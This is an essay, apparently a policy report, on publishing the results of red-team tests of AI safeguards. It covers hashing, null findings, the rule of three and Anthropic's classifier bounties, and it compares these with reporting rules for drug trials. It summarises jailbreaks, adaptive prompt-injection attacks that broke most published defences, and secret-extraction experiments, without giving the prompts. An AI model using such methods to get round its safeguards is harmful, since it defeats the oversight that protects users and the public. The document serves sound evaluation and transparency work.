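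In the monitoring example, the referee would let the sponsor remove the sampling rate but keep the misses in the report. The ruling should be public, even if it gives only the number of requests allowed, such as three of the sponsor's eight in full and two in part. A referee needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a real trade secret, and most people with that knowledge have worked for an AI company or hope to, which is another reason to choose the referee before the test.

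### A fingerprint of the full text

Readers may get the complete text only years later, and they will want to know that nobody has changed it in the meantime. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a computer file, makes this possible:

1. On the day the tester sends its draft to the sponsor, it saves the full text as a file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the file through a public formula such as SHA-256, which produces a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
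3. It publishes the string with the date, for instance in the notice that the test took place.
4. When the tester or the sponsor eventually releases the file and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the strings.

The random number stops a rival from working out the hidden text by guessing. Suppose a rival knew all of the text except a speed-up figure between 1.00 and 3.00. Without the random number, the rival could try all 201 values and see which one gave the published string.

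The tester can also hash each removed passage separately, with its own random number, so that the sponsor can release one passage without the others. A second hash of the full final text would later show what changed during the sponsor's review. Keeping the versions separate is good practice even without hashes. METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, and recommends the review of the earlier version because that is the one METR originally received.

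A matching hash proves only that the text existed when the hash was published and hasn't changed since. The text may still be false or leave out some of the tester's findings, and the redactions may be unjustified. A hash also doesn't ensure that the file will be released, and it is useless if the file is lost. A dishonest party could publish hashes of a harsh draft and a mild one, then reveal whichever it preferred, so the outsider who holds the test plan should accept only one hash for each numbered version.

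### Making the claim fit the published evidence

Authors can also withhold the evidence and limit their claims to what readers can check. The AAIMES guidance comes close to this when it asks evaluators for enough information to show how broadly their results apply. If evaluators can't give that information, it seems to follow that they should make a narrower claim.

The rule works well for the MLCommons benchmark. Maple and colleagues describe their attacks as representative of known techniques, but readers can't check this because the attacks are secret. The published evidence supports the claim that unsafe answers rose by about 7.6 percentage points when eight models faced eleven undisclosed attacks. (The analysis excludes a twelfth attack because of a scoring problem.) Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may be robust, or they may have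 failed to understand the altered requests. Maple and colleagues say this needs further investigation, and readers without the prompts can't conclude that these models resist jailbreaks.

The same rule would have done harm if applied to METR's November report. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. By Brinsa's account, the index gave a speed-up of about 1.9, but anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. If METR had used only that evidence, it would have had to allow that there might be hardly any speed-up and drop its conclusion about bottlenecks. Anthropic could then have removed an unwelcome conclusion by redacting the evidence for it.

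Narrowing a claim can make a safeguard look more effective than it did in the full test. Suppose a red team makes 200 attacks and the safeguard stops 190, or 95%. Fifty of the attacks used the same method, and eight of those got through. If the sponsor has the evidence on that method removed and the tester narrows its claim to the remaining attacks, the tester can truthfully report that the safeguard stopped 148 of 150, or 98.7%.

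When evidence is left out of a report, the way the tester states the claim it supports should depend on whom the claim favours. If the claim helps the sponsor, the tester should narrow it to what readers can check. If the claim is an adverse finding, the tester should state it in full and say that readers have only the tester's word for it. Testers can be wrong, and some gain from sounding alarming, so this may seem unfair to sponsors. A sponsor that redacted a trade secret can respond by releasing the evidence. If releasing it would help attackers, the sponsor can show it to the referee and ask for a public ruling on whether the finding holds up.

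## What an unsuccessful attack shows and how to report it

When a red team fails to break a system, it learns that its members did not find a way in with the time and access they had. This null result can still be good evidence if readers know how hard the team tried.

### The rule of three

Medicine has the same problem with complications that nobody has seen yet. When surgeons claimed that their series of keyhole operations had caused no deaths, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) that future operations could still cause one. They recommended the rule of three, a rule of thumb from a 1983 paper.

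Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound on p is about 3/n.

After 300 failed attacks, the upper bound on the success rate is 1% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts, and a 99.996% chance in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

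The 1% is an upper limit on the success rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate could be 0.01%, in which case 1,000 attempts would have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one success. A reader can't tell from the 300 failures which of these rates is closer to the truth. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that using the upper bound in further calculations to be cautious can backfire.

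If testers fail n times and an attacker will make m attempts, the upper bound on the attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.05^(m/n). An attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did could therefore have a 95% chance of success. To lower the bound to 5%, the testers need about 58 times as many failed attempts as the attacker will make, or about 58,000 for an attacker who makes 1,000.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small and fairly old AI model, without trying to trick it. An AI grader found no harmful answers when they made each request once, but when they made each request 100 times, it found at least one harmful answer to half of them. The first result was already weak evidence, because 50 failures only put an upper bound of 6% on the success rate per attempt, and at that rate at least one of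 a hundred attempts would almost always succeed.

### Opponents who learn

The rule of three assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In a drug trial, one patient's risk doesn't depend on what happened to the others. But an attacker who has read 300 refusals may make a much better attempt than the first, and then the rule doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply to a fixed list of old attacks, unless future attackers will choose from the same list.

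In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested defences against a program that tried to make a model reveal three secrets and revised its attacks after every round of ten. After 25 rounds, none of the defences had failed completely. Among the defences that relied on the model to protect itself, the two toughest lasted until rounds 247 and 277, when each went from almost no leakage to a critical leak in a single round. Some of the team work for a company that sells AI testing.

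Stopping the longer run after 270 rounds would have given 2,700 attacks without a critical leak, for a bound of about 0.1% per attack. The later break doesn't contradict that bound, since an event with a 0.1% chance should occur within a few thousand attempts. But the rule assumes that the attempt after a success also has a 0.1% chance, whereas an attacker who has found a working prompt can send it again.

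### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are AI models that check what users ask another model and what it answers, and block dangerous material. Anthropic tested them twice around the start of 2025. It was mainly looking for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to every question in a forbidden set. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private test with cash rewards, and Anthropic's web page of the same name (2025) describes a public challenge that followed.

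| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | 3–10 February 2025 |
| People | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had counted | Automatic grading |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |
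| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

In the public challenge, nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. If Anthropic had planned a five-day challenge, it would have had a second null finding to report.

The public break doesn't show that the private result was wrong. The private prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to sell, while the public challenge seems to have used newer, more permissive classifiers. Anthropic also says the automatic grader made the challenge easier than a real attack, because a criminal would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked.

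The private result was also consistent with a later break. If each active participant counts as one attempt, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.6% per person after 183 failures. The one universal jailbreak among 339 people in February is a rate of 0.3%, well below that bound, so it should have surprised only readers who took "nobody in 3,000 hours" to mean that nobody could succeed.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, since a partial one would also reveal worrying gaps. The paper by Sharma and colleagues does include partial results. In nine of the 113 reports from the private test, the model answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Sharma and colleagues think many of the high scores came from exploiting the grading, for example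 with very long answers. Readers can disagree with that interpretation because the paper gives the counts as well as the headline result.

Anthropic has since tested newer versions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours of testing on the latest version, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on an earlier one. They describe the latest version as the most robust system they evaluated. It may be, but there are too few flaws to show that it is more robust than the earlier one. If it were no better, testers would still have found one flaw or none about half the time.

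In the bounty programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for that earlier version. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Without the footnote, the bounty result would still have been accurate, but it would have misled readers about how well the system resisted attack.

### Twelve defences tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads, such as an email. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, usually after trying a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted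 its attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power. More than 90% of attacks then succeeded against most of the defences, and the success rate against one rose from 2% to 96%.

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 people. People and an automated attack both tried 29 scenarios. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of them, and the best person who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded. A null finding from one tester, even a very good one, is therefore weak evidence of what a crowd would find.

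The results show how a test without a comparison can mislead. A fixed attack failed every time against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, while an adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time. Anyone who added a useless defence to that model and ran the fixed attack would have reported a perfect score. CSET suggests always testing an unguarded version alongside the guarded one, which would expose this mistake.

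Earlier re-tests had similar results. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists three, which broke ten of ten defences, seven of nine, and thirteen of thirteen. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) adds one from 2025 that broke eight of eight. With the twelve above, that makes 50 breaks in 52 attempts. The true rate is probably lower, because researchers choose which defences to re-test and have less to publish if their attacks fail.

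Some defences have done better in later work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) re-tested a defence that works outside the model. Attack success stayed low, at 2.6% against an adaptive attack compared with 4.2% before. The sample was tiny (n = 3), and the paper leaves stronger attacks for future work.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the best result a defence can get from a test is that the test will "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The value of that failure as evidence depends on how good the attack was, so a report has to describe the attack.

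### What to state

When a drug study reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied for how long. A null finding from a red team needs somewhat more detail, because the search depends on the skill of the people doing it. It should state:

- The hours the testers worked, and whether they come from logs or from memory.
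- The money spent on pay, prizes and computing.
- The testers' skills, including knowledge of the subject as well as of attacks.
- Their access, including whether they knew how the defence worked. One of the twelve defences let through 76% of attacks by a program that didn't know its design, and 95% once it did.
- The exact version and settings, since the finding may expire when the developer changes the model.
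- The families of attack they tried, with the number of attempts in each, and the obvious ones they didn't try. If 300 attempts cover ten families equally, the rule of three gives a bound of 10% for each family, not 1%.
- What counted as success, who or what judged it, and how close the best attempt came.
- The stopping rule, and whether the testers still had ideas when they stopped.
- Whether the same testers had beaten comparable systems.

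The definition of a successful attack can decide the result. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, a filter that blocked any reply containing text from the model's secret instructions leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But the scoring program looked for the same text. If a reply had contained a secret in disguised form, the filter would probably have missed it and the scoring program would have recorded a failed attack.

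A team's track record gives a rough estimate of how much its clean report should lower the chance of a flaw. Suppose a team has tested ten comparable systems that somebody eventually broke, and broke into seven of them itself. It then has about a 70% chance of finding a flaw if one exists. The earlier examples used the same figure, and one clean report cut the chance of a flaw from 50% to 23%. If the team had broken into only one of the ten, its clean report would cut that chance only to 47%, a change hardly worth reporting.

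Testers should also report what they couldn't test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested defences against attackers who knew how each one worked, and identified the one defence it couldn't test that way within its budget.

### The same finding, reported twice

Here is a poor report of an invented test:

> Independent experts spent a month attacking Model X's chemical weapons safeguards and found no way around them.

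And a good one:

> Four testers failed to get Model X to answer any of eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. They worked 410 logged hours between 2 and 27 March 2026, at a cost of $38,000, and tested build 3.1 with the settings then in public use. Two of the testers had broken similar safeguards at other companies, and the other two were chemists with no experience of such attacks. The team knew how the safeguard worked but could not see its internal scores. They made 6,200 attempts across five families of attack, which an annex lists with the number of attempts in each. They did not try images, or languages other than English and Spanish. An attempt counted as a success if both chemists judged the answer at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's. The best attempt produced an answer 30% as detailed. The same attacks on the unguarded model got full answers to seven of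 the eight questions. The team stopped because it ran out of time, with two promising ideas untested. We give no success rate per attempt, because later attempts built on earlier ones.

Both reports could be accurate. A reader can see from the second that the attacks were strong enough to defeat an unguarded model, that the testers probably hadn't run out of ideas, and that a Russian speaker might do better. The next red team would know from this what to try first.

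### When failed attacks go unpublished

If nobody publishes failed attacks, other teams will repeat them. If ten teams each spend 200 hours on an approach that doesn't work, a report from the first team could have saved the others up to 1,800 hours. Some repetition is useful, since a failure by a more skilled team is new evidence, but a team should know about the earlier attempt before deciding to repeat it.

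Attacks also look more effective than they typically are when a paper reports only the best setting. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tried 36 settings of one attack on 100 harmful requests to a small open model. The best setting worked on 81% of the requests, about five times the average of roughly 16% across all settings.

Leaving out the weaker settings can also make a model look safer than it is, because different settings work on different requests. Each of the 100 requests got through under at least one of the 36 settings. On another model, the best setting worked on 17% of the requests, but 43% got through under at least one. Publishing the other settings would take researchers almost no extra work, since they had to run them all to find the best.

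Researchers sometimes record failed attacks as successes because their grading is too lenient. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that existing grading methods significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Nguyen and colleagues graded one type of attack in two ways. A program that only checked for common refusal phrases counted 96% of the attacks as successes, while an AI grader that looked for specific and convincing answers counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies and found that in 31 the model had merely translated the request back into English.

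### False comfort

One objection to publishing null findings is that people will read them as proof of safety. For this reason, tairc considers a clean run more dangerous than a dramatic failure, and CSET says people often treat a red team's result as a guarantee. Experiments on disclosure suggest that many readers are too trusting of what companies choose to tell them.

Keeping null findings private wouldn't remove this risk. A sponsor whose system passes a test will probably mention it in an announcement, and without a full report, readers would have only the sponsor's claim. They couldn't tell whether the defence had survived 400 hours of expert attack or had never been seriously tested.

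To reduce the risk, a headline should have the testers as its subject, as in "Four testers failed in 410 hours", and shouldn't call the system "safe" or "robust". The testing contract can also require the sponsor to quote the testers' one-sentence summary, including the hours and the main gaps, whenever it mentions the test in public.

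## What compulsory reporting did in medicine and psychology

Medicine has tried for more than twenty years to stop selective publication, using public registers, deadlines and the threat of heavy fines. Psychology has instead favoured having journals accept studies before anyone knows the results. Some of these rules changed what researchers did, but sponsors widely ignored others.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

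To get a new drug approved in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including results it doesn't share with doctors. The agency also sees each trial's plan before the trial starts. Researchers can therefore use the FDA's published reviews as a nearly complete list of trials to compare with those reported in medical journals.

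The psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues made this comparison in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), which covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. In a 2022 paper with the same main title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated it for 30 trials of four newer drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

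| Trials, by the FDA's verdict | Total | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs, positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Older drugs, negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Newer drugs, positive | 15 | 15 | – | 0 |
| Newer drugs, not positive | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

In the published papers on the older drugs, 48 of 51 trials (94%) favoured the drug. The FDA judged that the drug had succeeded in only 38 of 74 trials (51%). The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the full data. Turner's team couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them.

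The 11 older trials in the fourth column are harder for a reader to detect than the 22 that never appeared. The follow-up gives an example of this kind of report. One paper combined two failed trials of the drug desvenlafaxine, used a different statistical method for patients who had dropped out, and reported a significant benefit. Pooling the trials without changing the method would not have produced that result. The paper reported the separate failures on the fifth page of its results but not in its summary.

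With another of the newer drugs, vilazodone, the pattern was cruder. Both successful trials reached the journals and all five unsuccessful ones stayed out.

Reporting improved. The share of unsuccessful trials with an honest published report rose from 11% to 47%. (The 11% is 4 of 37 trials, because the follow-up classifies one of the older trials differently.) The exaggeration of the drugs' effect halved, and it disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. They found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs.

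They think new rules probably played a major part, but they can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the lawsuits and bad publicity in the same years. The newer trials were also about three times as large, and a large failed trial may be harder to leave unpublished. The comparison covers only whether one class of drugs works, so it doesn't show whether companies became more open about harms.

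### Registering a trial before it starts

A trial register is a public database in which researchers record their plans for a trial. An entry gives the treatment, the number of patients, and the primary outcome, the one measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. Outsiders can then notice if a trial's results never appear, and can compare the finished paper with the plan.

The US government opened its trial register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it. In 2004, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would publish only trials that had been registered in advance. In 2005, registrations rose by 73% in five months. The editors could not fine anyone, but researchers wanted to publish in their journals. Enforcement was still patchy, and Turner and colleagues note that many journals that ostensibly support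 the policy still publish trials that were registered late or not at all.

American law also requires registration, but allows it up to 21 days after the first patient enrolls. The delay makes little difference to a drug trial that lasts a year, but it would defeat the purpose of registering adversarial tests. Many tests of AI models end within 21 days, so a sponsor could wait for the result before deciding whether to register.

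Kaplan and Irvin tried to measure the effect of registration in their 2015 study, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*. They collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

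The later researchers had registered their trials and the earlier ones had not. About half of the later trials found a benefit on some measure other than the primary outcome, and without a registered plan, researchers might have presented that benefit as the main result. But every registered trial was also recent, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from other changes over time. For example, ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help. Still, a fall from 57% to 8% is large, and registration seems likely to explain some of it.

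### Outcomes that changed after registration

A registered plan is useful only if somebody compares it with the published paper. The COMPare project, led by the doctor Ben Goldacre at Oxford, compared the two for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report the outcomes they planned and to explain any changes.

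Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without labelling them as new. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, typically after about three months.

Some editors disputed the project's method. A discrepancy doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead, and leaving out a minor secondary measurement may do no harm. But a handful of outsiders found problems in most of the papers, even though these prestigious journals had rules against such discrepancies and could check for them in public registers. The editors evidently weren't doing so routinely.

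The equivalent in an adversarial test is a change in what counts as a successful attack. If the plan counts any useful answer to a forbidden question and the report counts only complete instructions, a safeguard can go from failing to passing without any change in its behaviour. A deposited plan lets readers notice the changed definition, but a protocol should also name someone who must compare the plan with the report before publication.

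### Accepting a study before its results exist

Even after a study is registered, journals can reject it because its results are dull, and researchers can decide not to write it up. Registered reports remove much of that freedom. Researchers send a journal their question and methods before they collect data. Reviewers criticise the plan while it can still change, and the journal then promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided that the researchers follow the plan.

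In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared all 71 registered reports they could find in psychology with 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. They looked at the first hypothesis in each paper. The data supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The promise to publish doesn't explain the whole gap, because researchers chose which format to use and some may choose a registered report for an idea they doubt. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, often because someone suspected that the original finding was wrong. But even among those that tested something new, only 50% supported their hypothesis. Psychologists would have to be very good at predicting results to be right 96% of the time, as in the ordinary papers, so those papers probably give the more distorted picture.

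More than 300 journals offered registered reports by late 2021, but Turner and colleagues regret that the major medical journals had been slow to adopt them. Researchers have little reason to write up failed attacks, and the format could help if a journal or conference reviewed a red team's plan before testing begins and promised to publish even if the team breaks nothing. That promise wouldn't stop a sponsor from refusing access or invoking a confidentiality clause, so the sponsor would also have to agree to publication in the testing contract.

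### A posting law with unused fines

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made trial results public without going through journals. It requires sponsors of many trials to post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year after the last patient is measured for the primary outcome. The law doesn't cover the earliest safety trials, and sponsors can get a certificate to delay posting in some cases, such as while a product awaits approval. The government took ten years to bring in a detailed rule that settled which trials the law covers. The rule also provides for fines of more than $10,000 a day.

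DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole register in September 2019 and found 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 1,722 of them (41%) on time. They had posted another 964 late, bringing the total to 64%, and had not posted the remaining 1,523. The share posted on time had stopped rising in July 2018, only months after the first deadlines under the new rule.

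DeVito and colleagues counted only results on the register, so some of the missing results may have appeared in journals. They didn't assess the quality of the results, and they excluded trials when the data didn't make clear whether the law covered them.

Companies reported results on time more often than universities, and sponsors with many trials were much more punctual than those with few. The US government's own trials had the lowest rate, with 31% reported on time. Once a trial was overdue, however, a company's results were more likely than other sponsors' to stay unreported.

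An internal FDA analysis, which the agency announced in spring 2026, found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very likely covers, compared with 36% in 2019, though the two counts use different methods. On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

The FDA sends a private warning, called a pre-notice, and then a public notice of noncompliance before it can seek a fine. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight notices since 2021. In July 2026, the FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed no fine for any of the eight cases. The agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo,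 2026).

The current maximum fine for late reporting is $15,107 a day, or about $5.5 million for a year's delay, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2200 Sponsors*. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no evidence that any had been imposed.

### Why the regulator held back

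In 2023, the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines asked the FDA to send at least 250 pre-notices a year and to fine sponsors who ignored its notices. The agency refused both requests (FDA, 2024). It wrote that no software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so its staff have to check each case by hand, often in confidential documents. A fine requires evidence, witnesses and possibly a hearing, and the sponsor can appeal as far as a federal court. The agency preferred to use its limited staff time where it expected the greatest benefit to public health.

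The letter also contains some evidence that warnings work. By December 2023, the FDA had issued five notices of noncompliance, and all five cases had been resolved without a fine. But five notices in several years won't worry other sponsors. The agency did agree to one inexpensive measure and set up a public dashboard of pre-notices, which Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* describes.

People disagree about why so many results are missing. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold, who write for a blog on FDA law, think some sponsors may do so, but in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff who have left, and sponsors that no longer exist. Government trials support their view, since public agencies have no share price to protect and still have a poor reporting record.

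Because some sponsors report late out of carelessness, a sponsor hiding a bad result can still pass for a disorganised one. If a regulator chases every late report, including the harmless ones, it is much easier to tell why the remaining reports are missing.

Outsiders help press sponsors for overdue results. DeVito and colleagues built a website that names each overdue trial and its sponsor. According to the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, the site was still being updated in November 2026. They could build it because the register is public and each entry includes a date that determines the deadline. Doing the same for adversarial tests of AI models would require a comparable list.

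### Europe's empty documents

A European Union law that took effect in 2022 also gives sponsors a year to post results, on a new register called CTIS. The first 234 trials have now come due. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* reports that sponsors posted results on time for 116 of them and late for 20, and published nothing substantive for the other 98. These are early cases among more than 8,400 relevant trials on the register, so the rate may improve as sponsors get used to the requirement.

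Bruckner, who founded the campaign group TranspariMED and led the study, also checked the contents of the files. In 47 files submitted as results, the sponsor had left out data on a primary outcome, the number of participants, or both. Sometimes the team couldn't tell whether the trial had recruited any patients. The register accepted any PDF, and Bruckner concludes that regulators never checked what the files contained.

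If a rule requires only "a report" by a certain date, the sponsor of an adversarial test could comply with a page stating that experts had examined the system and made helpful suggestions. The protocol has to list what the report must contain, such as the hours worked and the number of successful attacks, and someone has to reject any report that omits these items.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) replied to health groups in July 2026, in its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network*. It promised email reminders, better monitoring by country, and regular public counts of trials with results by the end of the year. It also said that earlier measures had increased reporting on the previous register, so reminders may have some effect.

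National regulators decide on fines. RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation, reported on an older TranspariMED survey of ten countries. Seven had a legal framework for reporting results, but three of those had not yet set a penalty. Most of the other four had maximum fines of €25,000 to €50,000, and Belgium's was €250,000. A large drug company would hardly notice the smaller sums. Bruckner is still asking when a national agency will impose the first fine under the new law.

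### Which rules sponsors obeyed

| Rule | Public list of trials | Deadline for results | Who checks | Cost of ignoring the rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval of new drugs | No, but the FDA sees plans in advance | With the application | FDA reviewers | The company can't sell the drug | The FDA got results that journals lacked |
| Journal editors' registration policy | Yes | None | Editors, unevenly | The journal may reject the paper | Registrations rose 73% in five months |
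| US posting law | Yes | One year | The FDA, in selected cases | Large fines, unused as of July 2026 | 41% on time and 64% in all by September 2019 |
| EU posting law | Yes | One year | National regulators | Fines that vary by country | 50% on time and 58% in all among the first trials due |

The two posting laws have a public list and a clear deadline, but sponsors still missed the deadline about half the time or more. These made the failures visible, which is a gain, but didn't prevent them. The laws lacked both a penalty that sponsors expected to pay and someone to check every case.

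DeVito and colleagues believe that compliance will improve only when regulators routinely impose fines and other sanctions. They may be right, but there is no direct evidence from these laws, because the American regulator has never routinely imposed sanctions. The better evidence for penalties comes from drug approval and the journals' policy, where sponsors stood to lose something they wanted. A company that withholds a failed trial from the FDA puts its application at risk, and the agency can reject it without going to court.

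This suggests an easier way to enforce a publication protocol than fining people afterwards. Before signing a contract, a customer or insurer could ask an AI developer for a full list of the tests it has begun, with a report for each. The customer would need no legal powers, because a developer that wanted the business would have to supply any missing reports. This works only if the customer can check the list, as the FDA can because it receives plans in advance.

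### A trial and an attack

A drug trial estimates a treatment's average effect by giving it to many patients under a fixed procedure, and every result moves the estimate a little. Sponsors and journals hid or disguised 33 of the 36 disappointing antidepressant trials, which made the drugs look about a third more effective. When Turner's team put the missing trials back, the drugs still did better than a placebo.

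An attacker needs only one way to break a safeguard. If 19 red teams fail and the twentieth finds a method that works every time, the safeguard is broken even though the average result is excellent. Withholding the twentieth team's report would make the safeguard look secure, so a rule on releasing results matters even more for adversarial tests than for drug trials.

Fixing the procedure in advance matters less for adversarial tests than for drug trials, where registration protects against flukes. If a drug does nothing and researchers check 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect in either direction. Naming a single outcome beforehand cuts that chance to 5%. Anyone with access can check a working attack by running it again, so it is still evidence of a hole even if the red team dropped its plan and found it by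 accident.

Protection against flukes matters when the report gives a rate, such as the share of attacks a safeguard stops, because testers can choose the attacks, the grader or the stopping point after seeing the results. It also matters for null findings, because readers need to know that the team didn't define success so narrowly that success was impossible.

A drug trial is also much harder to hide than an adversarial test. It needs patients, doctors, hospitals and usually an ethics committee, so many people know about it. A developer's employee can attack a model alone in an afternoon. A register of adversarial tests would therefore work much better for tests by outside teams, who can register the tests themselves, than for tests inside the company.

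### Pre-registration in AI evaluation

Some AI researchers have begun to pre-register their own tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, includes a question about whether anyone deposited a public, dated plan before building the evaluation. The plan should state what the evaluation will measure, what access the testers will have, and how they will choose or exclude tasks. Readers can then see when there was no plan, but the format can't force anyone to write one.

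*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a strict version of preregistration. The researchers tested three leading models. Before each set of experiments, they wrote a file containing their predictions, the exact prompts, the criteria for passing and the programs that would judge the answers. They then computed a hash of the file. Software recalculated the hash every time someone submitted a change to the project, so nobody could quietly reword a criterion. If the researchers found a mistake in a criterion, they kept the original file as the reference for the experiments they had already run.

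A hash doesn't show whether the researchers tried the experiment before they wrote the file. This is a bigger problem in AI than in medicine, because a test that costs a few dollars and takes an hour is easy to run in secret, "pre-register" and run again. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a solution. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired answer.) The researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026, they deposited a final plan that applied only to unreleased models from four named companies. They then ran it on the six eligible models that came out afterwards. The first, Grok 4.20, was the main test, and they used the other five to check whether the result lasted.

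The researchers couldn't have tried the analysis on those models beforehand, and the plan's eligibility rules made it hard to pick convenient ones. An outside red team could do the same by depositing its plan before a developer announces its next model. The method is weaker for a developer, whose staff can use a model for months before the public hears of it. A developer would have to deposit the plan before training the model, or at least before its staff began to attack it.

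## Should release of negative findings be compulsory?

Laws on drug trials require sponsors to publish results that they would sometimes rather hide. The argument for a similar law on adversarial tests goes like this:

1. People who rely on a system need to know how it failed.
2. When release is voluntary, sponsors mostly publish what makes them look good.
3. Delay and redaction can keep the harm from publishing small.
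4. Release should therefore be compulsory.

The dispute is mainly about adverse findings, since few sponsors would object to publishing a failed attack.

### The premises

Customers who learn of a flaw can stop buying the product or use it more carefully. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the examples of a patient who takes a drug only with meals to avoid a side effect, and a driver who slows down in snow because the car tends to skid. Similarly, a school that learned a chatbot's safeguards fail in long conversations could keep its pupils' sessions short.

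But the people a dangerous AI model might hurt are often not its customers. Someone who lives near the target of a chemical attack gains little from having read that a chatbot's safeguard was weak. They need someone with power over the developer to know about the weakness and act on it. For some findings, then, telling a regulator matters more than telling the public.

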